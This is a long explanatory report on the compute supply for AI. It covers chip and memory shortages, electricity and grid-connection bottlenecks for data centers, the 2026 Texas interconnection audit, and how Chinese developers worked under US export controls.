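Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also found that growth in the capacity added each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose companies add one unit of capacity in 2022, six times as much in 2023, and then 2.5 times as much each year as the year before:

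| Year | Added | Growth in additions | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

After a surge in new chips, total capacity grows faster than annual additions for a few years because the existing stock is small. The two growth rates then converge. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 fit this pattern, with total capacity tripling and additions reaching 2.7 times their 2024 level. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow to about the same rate, so the average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is too high to use as a forecast.

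A single supplier can grow much faster than total supply. Broadcom, an American company that helps Google produce its AI chips, called TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of about two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the average chip was about 20% more powerful. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the capacity of all the world's AI chips at just over 15 million in January.

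All of these figures are estimates, because chip companies usually report revenue rather than the number of chips they sold. Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices. It estimates that Nvidia shipped between 356,000 and 501,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2023. Growth in additions appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the slowdown isn't statistically significant. The slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

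### Investment and the fear of another glut

Shortages may end on their own, because high prices attract investment. In packaging, for example, TSMC expanded its capacity fivefold in less time than many wafer factories take to build. NAND flash may be next. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that NAND supply will loosen in the second half of 2027, partly because new capacity will open and partly because consumer demand will be weak.

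High prices did much less to prevent the shortage of DRAM. After ChatGPT appeared, AI companies spent heavily on Nvidia's chips, but TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. Memory was not yet scarce, so its makers were losing money while Nvidia's sales grew rapidly. By the time memory prices rose, it was too late to build factories that could produce memory in 2026.

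Memory makers also remember earlier booms, when high prices led everyone to build at once and the new factories opened after demand had cooled. These cycles bankrupted one company after another, and the industry shrank from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Orders can also overstate demand. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers tried to make sure they got enough chips by ordering more than they needed, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders were left with unused capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI is real. TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even though they pay less.

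SK Hynix could afford to expand faster. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of its third-quarter profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-time gains on another investment. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three big manufacturers will earn $1.7 trillion from DRAM between 2026 and 2028 and have $1.3 trillion in cash left after investment. When three companies control most of a market, each can profit from limiting its expansion as long as the others don't expand much faster.

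Long-term agreements pass some of the risk of expansion to customers. SK Hynix has signed them for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. In August, Kwak said he saw little risk of oversupply and expected any future downturn to be gradual, according to 钛媒体's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*. But by late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half since mid-year, as Ganglani reports, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

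### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Memory makers also ship their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to TSMC for packaging, so nearly all leading AI chips pass through the same company. A war, blockade or earthquake could therefore cut off the supply suddenly. Shortages so far have slowed growth without reducing output. If computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, a full year without new chips would leave companies with just the chips they already owned, which would provide 40% of the expected capacity.

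TSMC is building factories outside Taiwan, including in Japan and Germany. Its first plant in Arizona already makes chips of the "4-nanometer" generation, and the company plans five more plants there as part of a $165 billion investment. These factories will slowly reduce dependence on Taiwan, but they won't relieve the shortage soon. Customers booked the entire output of the fourth Arizona plant before TSMC started building it.

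### Has manufacturing slowed the growth of compute?

By early 2026, manufacturing was clearly limiting sales of AI chips. Sales figures alone can't show whether growth slowed because factories were full or because customers wanted less, but rents help to distinguish the two, since a shortage of supply should raise them and weaker demand should lower them. In early 2026, rents for both the H100 and the B200 were rising. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and it was postponing maintenance to run its "3-nanometer" production lines at or above their planned limits.

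A chip shortage is a weaker explanation for why annual growth in computing power fell from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards. The 2023 surge started from a very small base, and no manufacturer could have sustained it. The performance of a single AI chip improves about 1.6-fold a year, so sixfold growth in computing power requires 3.75 times as many chips each year. AI chip designers used 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025. If their use had grown 3.75-fold a year, they would have needed 45% of the 2025 supply in 2026 and 169% of it in 2027.

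Counting H100-equivalents may also understate what the new chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The tightest constraint also differs between companies. In late 2025, Microsoft was most concerned about energy, but a few months later OpenAI's executives said their main constraint had shifted from power to chips. CNAS notes that one shortage can lead to another. If a company expects to be short of electricity, it orders fewer chips because it couldn't run them, and manufacturers then have less reason to build factories. If the power arrives sooner than expected, the chips to use it may not be available for several years.

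## Electricity supply for AI data centers

In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the size of training runs before chips or data did. Two years later, the largest AI sites have a capacity of about a gigawatt each, and the capacity of the largest site has more than doubled every year. Many other projects have opened late. The United States, which has most of the large sites, generates enough electricity over a year, but it is short of grid connections, transformers and turbines. Some regions also have little spare capacity in the few hours when demand peaks. Some AI companies have avoided the longest waits by generating their own power.

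### The power needed for one training run

Epoch AI started from the 27 megawatts that Llama 3.1 405B's training cluster needed and expected a run in 2030 to use 5,000 times as much compute. Without any savings, that would take 136 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power plants. Epoch expected three savings:

power needed in 2030 = 27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

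Chips had become about 28% more energy-efficient each year since 2010, and at that rate their efficiency would improve roughly fourfold by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double efficiency again. The factor of 3 comes from longer training runs, which had been growing about 20% longer each year. A run that takes three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment, although it uses the same amount of energy.

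Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on them:

| Changed assumption | Total saving | Power needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24-fold | 6 GW |
| Chips improve 40% a year, the recent pace of leading AI chips | 45-fold | 3 GW |
| Training runs get no longer | 8-fold | 17 GW |

Longer training is the least dependable of the power savings. Tripling Llama's 72-day training run would extend it to about seven months, and developers want to start new runs sooner than that to use better methods.

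A year later, Epoch worked with EPRI, a research institute that serves electric utilities, on a new forecast that allowed for this. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, hardware efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs get only 10–20% longer. The power needed then grows between 4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20) and 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10), or 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold historically. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025, compared with 22 for GPT-4, and Epoch concluded that the largest in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. It did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

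Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) anticipates that a single training run will need a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028, while EPRI expected only 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028. Anthropic was asking the US government for faster permits, so it had a reason to stress how much power it would need.

### Forecasts for all AI data centers

Huber and Mills greatly overestimated the internet's electricity use in 1999, but at least one early forecast for AI was too low. According to Anthropic, the equipment maker Schneider Electric predicted in 2023 that AI data centers worldwide would need 14 to 19 gigawatts by 2028. By the end of 2025, AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts, as much as New York State uses at its peak (Epoch AI's *AI energy use*).

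The joint forecast by EPRI and Epoch may also be too low. They considered more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible worldwide by 2030, including more than 50 in the United States, up from an estimated 5 in mid-2025. If the United States has half of the world's capacity, as Epoch assumes, it had about 15 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and its energy efficiency 1.4-fold, power capacity will grow about 1.8-fold a year and pass 100 gigawatts around the start of 2028.

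In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. The two forecasts for 2030 are compatible. At 60% of full power on average, 100 gigawatts of AI capacity would use about 530 terawatt-hours, leaving about as much for other computing as all data centers used in 2024. But if AI capacity grew 1.8-fold every year until 2030, AI alone would use about three times the IEA's total. Under the IEA projection, the present trend could therefore last only about two more years.

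### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by *IT power*, the power capacity of the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20–40%. Epoch estimates IT power from satellite images, permits and counts of chips or cooling units. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | Main user | IT power in November 2026 | Planned IT power |
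|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | Less than 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft and OpenAI | Less than 824 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |

Colossus 2 had the most power in September 2026, before New Carlisle passed it. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

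By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's first Colossus in 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The record for power capacity doubled every ten months. Computing capacity thus grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so each watt supplied about 40% more computing capacity every year, which agrees with the measured improvement in leading AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found somewhat slower growth over a longer period, with performance doubling every nine months. Each year, companies used 1.6 times as many chips, and the chips were 1.6 times as fast as the year before.

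If the power record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 3.6 gigawatts in May 2028. The largest project that Epoch tracks, Fairwater, should have about 2.3 gigawatts by then. A bigger site could still open in time, because Epoch includes planned sites only once construction has started, and companies have built the largest sites in less than two years. But Anthropic expected developers to want 5 gigawatts for a single training run in 2028, which will probably require combining several sites.

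### Electricity without a connection

In 2023, American power plants could produce about 1,200 gigawatts at once but produced 477 on average. Data centers can't use all of the difference, because solar and wind plants often produce far less than their maximum and grid operators need other plants for peak hours and breakdowns. The electricity also has to reach the site.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the main shortage is of grid connections rather than electricity. Before a new power plant or large customer can join the grid, the grid operator simulates its effect on power flows at peak demand. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator works out what an upgrade would cost, and the applicant decides whether to pay. If the applicant agrees, the utility then has to build the upgrade. The median power plant waited less than 20 months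 for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centers wait in a separate queue that works similarly.

Grid operators handle applications to connect in the order they arrive, and applying costs little, so developers apply before they have customers or in several places for the same project. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. When one project drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it, because those studies were based on upgrades that nobody will now build. One 242-megawatt wind farm's share of the upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started operating.

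Cautious planning makes grid upgrades larger. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes planners for assuming that every large customer will draw full power at the same time. They also treat a site's own batteries and generators as a possible extra burden on the grid, though these could reduce the power the site draws from it.

The site in Abilene shows how the local grid can limit a data center's growth. The Information reported that the campus could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until it had new transmission lines, which would take several years. The developer expected those eight buildings to reach 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. In June, Epoch counted only half of the computing capacity it projected for November.

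SemiAnalysis also thinks that generation will be a major bottleneck. It calculates spare capacity by taking the capacity that planners can count on at the peak and subtracting peak demand and the required reserve. It estimates that the United States already has almost no spare capacity and will have a shortfall by 2027. There are signs of this in the market. In 2025, PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future capacity to meet projected demand. Its auction cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier.

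The two shortages are linked, because slow grid connections for power plants leave less generation for everyone else. According to Works in Progress, PJM's auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects that had waited at least five years had been on the grid.

### Waiting for equipment and permits

A data center takes much less time to build than most of the things that supply it. The table combines figures from Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, a law firm's guide, with those of Anthropic and Epoch AI:

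| Project or equipment | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Largest AI data centers | Less than 2 years |
| Large transformer | 1–3 years |
| Gas engines | 1–3 years |
| Large gas turbine | 2–4 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 4–6 years |
| New transmission line | More than 10 years |

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity before it enters a building, were so scarce that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own, a manager at the company told The Information. Turbine makers, like memory makers, need time to expand, and their orders are often booked out to 2028–2030.

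Most of these waits occur because supply takes time to catch up with demand, and they are shorter in other countries. Anthropic notes that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen in the United States, and that Chinese regulators usually issue construction permits within three to six months. American utilities also have little recent experience of expanding supply, because electricity demand barely grew between 2005 and 2023.

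### Local opposition

Local residents can stop a data center project even if it has funding, chips and promised electricity. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that American voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. In September, the board of Loudoun County, part of the world's largest data center cluster in Northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

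Many opponents of data centers worry about their electricity bills. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household's bill, so a 20% increase would add 6–10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on. Across the four grids they studied, data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused. Making them pay the rest might weaken the opposition and would cost the industry little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars it spends on construction.

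### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. The order stopped new approvals until the audit is complete, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). Developers must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power sources, and electricity and water use. The grid operator, ERCOT, also halted a new process for studying large projects in batches.

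Abbott was reacting to a queue of 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. The grid's record demand, set on July 22, was 91 gigawatts (POWER, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). The queue contains more than 1,800 projects (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). Developers had requested about four times as much power for data centers in Texas as EPRI and Epoch considered plausible for AI worldwide in 2030. Most of these projects will never exist, so the queue is a poor measure of future demand. But it delays serious applicants, and an audit that removed the others could eventually speed up connections.

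Texas had already begun to make speculation more expensive. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to enter the first batch study. That comes to $50 million for a gigawatt, which is a small sum for a company building a site worth tens of billions.

As of late August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The pause mainly affects sites that would open in later years, since sites already connected can keep running. It may not apply to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those that generate all their own power without a grid connection. The order therefore gives developers another reason to build their own power plants.

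### How many projects run late

Of 110 data center projects planned for 2025, 26% ran late and another 10% quietly changed their opening dates, according to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate cited in Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). In February 2026, Sightline expected power constraints and equipment shortages to delay 30–50% of that year's projects. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expected 50–60% of projects to miss their developers' timelines of one to two years. A project may be late for reasons other than a lack of power.

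A steady rate of delay would reduce new capacity each year without slowing its growth rate. Suppose planned additions double every year and 40% of each year's projects slip by one year. Companies would then complete 60% of the current year's projects and 40% of the previous year's, which were half the size. The total is 80% of the planned amount every year, so companies reach any given level about four months late, but additions still double annually. Growth slows only if a rising share of projects runs late or the delays get longer.

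Arshad also reports a much-quoted estimate by the insurance broker Howden that power to American data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2%. The 19% figure is hard to reconcile with the government's data. It would mean a 77-fold increase in 25 years, whereas Berkeley Lab's figures imply that data centers' electricity use grew roughly sixfold between 2000 and 2023. Howden may have counted different sites. However, 19% is close to Berkeley Lab's figure of 18% a year for 2018 to 2023.

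Comparing the two growth rates also exaggerates the problem, because data centers are a small part of the total. Howden estimates that they used about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025. If that 5% grew by 19% in a year and everything else stayed the same, the total would grow by about 1%. But the new demand is concentrated in a few places and accumulates over time. Howden calculated that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from sources outside the grid to keep their share at 5% until 2030. The firm considers that unlikely.

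### Generating power on site

When xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. That was enough to power about 4,700 of its 100,000 H100 chips, at 1,700 watts per chip including cooling. xAI brought in gas turbines with a capacity of 422 megawatts to power the site while it waited for the utility to upgrade its connection. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, although the grid is usually cheaper and more reliable.

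Companies pay more for electricity to open data centers sooner because electricity costs much less than the data centers themselves. OpenAI's Abilene site should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 gigawatts. Spread over five years, $40 billion is about $8 billion a year. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a year of electricity at full power costs about $530 million. A company that pays twice that price to open a year early therefore spends an extra $530 million and gains a year's use of the site.

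Building a complete power supply costs more than buying electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips in a training run would cost around 40% as much as the chips themselves. It thought developers could expand gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to.

On-site gas power is quick to build only for companies that can get the equipment. Getting a new large turbine takes two to four years, so developers also buy smaller engines, which are quicker to install but can produce more emissions. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that xAI had 200 megawatts running at Colossus 2 six months after it acquired the site. The company planned to have more than a gigawatt by the end of that quarter, but Epoch estimates that it still had slightly less than that in November 2026. It also faced a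 growing backlash over pollution and its use of energy infrastructure across the state line in Mississippi.

Existing power plants could also supply data centers. Constellation Energy announced in 2024 that it would restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for about $1.6 billion and sell the power to Microsoft. It expected the reactor to run again in 2028, so even a restart takes about four years. The United States also has only a few closed reactors in good enough condition to restart. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, from the American policy research organization RAND, describes existing plants as the most practical option before 2030. The best single site it identifies, the Rockport plant in Indiana, could supply an estimated 4.2 gigawatts, just above the low end of what EPRI and Epoch expect one training run to need.

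Buying power from a working plant is quicker, but it can take that power away from other customers. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data center in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs, and tried to limit it to 300 megawatts.

### Using less power at peak hours

Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on ERCOT's grid went unused half the time. A data center that reduced its use during the peaks could run on this idle capacity.

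The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* reports that Duke University researchers calculated the American grid could take about 100 gigawatts of such data centers, without new power plants or lines, if the data centers gave up 0.5% of their annual electricity. On average, they would cut their power by a quarter for two hours at a time. Giving up 0.5% is equivalent to shutting down for about 44 hours a year, or cutting power by a quarter for about 175 hours.

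This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's claim that spare capacity is almost gone, because that claim is about how much new demand the grid could serve at the peak. The Duke team estimated how much it could serve if the new customers used less power at those times.

A developer could meet the condition with batteries instead of slowing its chips. Covering a quarter of a 1-gigawatt site's demand for two hours takes 500 megawatt-hours of storage. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $125 million, a tiny share of the site's cost. Some peaks last longer than two hours and would need larger batteries, backup generators or a reduction in computing. A training run could tolerate that reduction, since 175 hours at three-quarters power would delay it by less than two days.

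The 100 gigawatts is an upper estimate for the whole country. Spare capacity in one region doesn't help a site where the local line is full, and planners have to trust that data centers will cut their use. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, runs Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports a more cautious view from the US energy secretary's advisory board, that operators can route some inference to regions with spare power but still need power at all hours. A 2025 Texas law makes some of this flexibility compulsory. When the grid is so short of power that utilities have to disconnect customers, they must cut off large new customers, except critical ones.

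### Training across several sites

A developer can also split a training run between sites that each have a smaller power supply. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronized data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. In 2024, Epoch expected that a well-funded company could secure about 8 gigawatts this way by 2030, compared with 2 to 5 gigawatts at one campus. It assumed that American AI data centers would have about 30 gigawatts by then and that one company could use 26% of that capacity for a single run.

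In October 2025, Epoch described how a 10-gigawatt training run could be split across about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. It still expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because a single campus avoids the cost and complexity of linking distant ones. Distributed training would become more attractive if local limits kept sites at 1 or 2 gigawatts, but it would not relieve a national shortage of turbines or transformers.

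### Has power slowed frontier training?

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, a change from its 2024 study. It also judged that a national AI project could supply enough electricity for one very large centralized training run, and that power would not become a tighter limit than chips for some time. Cost supports this view, since electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs and companies can afford expensive ways to get it. The capacity of the largest data center has also kept doubling every ten months, which would not have happened if power were a firm limit.

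Others see electricity as the main constraint. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, written nine months before Epoch's newsletter, calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy. Such statements from executives carry some weight because their companies buy the power, but executives also want faster permits, which gives them a reason to emphasize shortages. By early 2026, OpenAI's executives were more concerned about chips than about power.

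Grid delays have postponed individual projects, limited the size of some sites and made on-site gas power common, but total AI capacity has kept growing quickly. The delays could have a stronger effect in the future, because companies that ordered turbines early have already used the easiest way around the grid, and opposition from voters and state governments grew sharply in 2026.

In none of these cases is a frontier training run known to have started late for lack of power. The first Colossus came closest, because its grid connection could have run less than 5% of its chips, but xAI used turbines and trained Grok 3 there within months. The delays at Abilene concern buildings and computing capacity, and OpenAI could train elsewhere in the meantime. Developers rarely publish their training schedules, so a delay could go unnoticed. A power shortage may also make a training run smaller without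 delaying it. For example, a company that expects 1 gigawatt of power instead of 2 gigawatts could order fewer chips, plan a smaller model and train it on time.

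## How AI progressed where compute was scarce

A shortage of chips slows AI less if developers can get better results from the chips they have. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese models have stayed roughly seven months behind American ones. In 2026, American companies lacked the compute to serve all their customers and rationed their services, but their best models kept improving quickly. Neither case isolates the effect of scarcity, because Chinese developers could rent foreign chips and learn from foreign models, and American companies had more compute than ever, though demand had grown even faster.

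### DeepSeek and the export controls

In October 2022, the US Department of Commerce began requiring licenses to sell China chips that combined very fast calculation with very fast links to other chips. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 in the number formats AI uses but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. A year later, the department restricted the H800 too. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade outlet, the department has considered applications to sell China the H200, a successor to the H100, since January 2026, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States.

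DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Its technical report of December 2024 gives the training time as 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and the cost as $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek noted in the report that this cost excluded earlier research and experiments. Meta had reported 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B.

Much of the saving came from a design called *mixture of experts*. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-eighteenth of what a conventional model with the same number of parameters would have needed. Such a model would probably have performed better, so the saving at equal performance is smaller. DeepSeek also did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers. To cope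 with the H800's links, which were slow because of export controls, it assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing communication. A developer with H100s would have had less need to do this.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 rivaled on some tests, took ten times as much. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, R1 revealed that the gap between the United States and China was far narrower than people had thought. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, as many investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in history. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the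 largest cloud companies still increased their capital spending by about 70% that year.

DeepSeek has described limited compute as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

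### Huawei's data center in Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*Our latest work*). The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
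| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |

Horinger therefore gets only about 40% as much computing from each watt and each dollar. Epoch estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales and inferred the site's power from its cooling equipment, as it does for other sites. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the cooling equipment implied 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. Epoch checked this figure against the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

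Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 should already have 1.8 million in early 2027. Horinger is only one Chinese site, so this comparison doesn't measure China's total compute, but it supports Xataka's conclusion that China is short of chips rather than electricity. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand for its AI chips even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's low output mainly to a lack of high-bandwidth memory.

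Chinese developers use domestic chips mostly to run models. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia. At their announced speed, the chips would provide about as much computing as Horinger does now. DeepSeek plans to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer to train on Western chips for at least a few years. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that some training runs now use Chinese chips.

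### How far Chinese and open models lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. To measure a lag, it compares the date when a model reached a given score with the date when the leading models first did. It has measured this lag for Chinese models and for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download.

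| Comparison | Average lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models. The open-weight lag is therefore a poor measure of how well China copes with export controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, estimates that Chinese models lag by 6.5 months in 2026, according to ServerNews. In April, the China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that they trailed by "several months or more".

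A gap can also look smaller when measured in months than in points. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The best American model had a rating of 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. On a standard chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports the difference as only 2.7%, a much-quoted figure that Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) traces to Arena. This percentage makes the countries look almost equal, but it means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it without changing anyone's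 preferences.

It is unclear whether the lag is changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has said the gap between the countries may also be widening.

### Stockpiles, foreign chips and copied answers

Chinese developers had more compute than the export controls were supposed to allow. High-Flyer, the investment fund that created DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and the H800 remained legal for another year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the vast majority of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, the main type at Horinger, to fill orders from intermediaries.

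Smugglers also supplied chips to China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At an assumed $40,000 per H100, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, roughly Horinger's capacity.

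Renting chips abroad is a larger source of compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers in 2026, out of 4.6 million in total, and will have 2.8 million at the end of 2027. But the totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, both by counting chips and by estimating how much compute its models would need, but gives the figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

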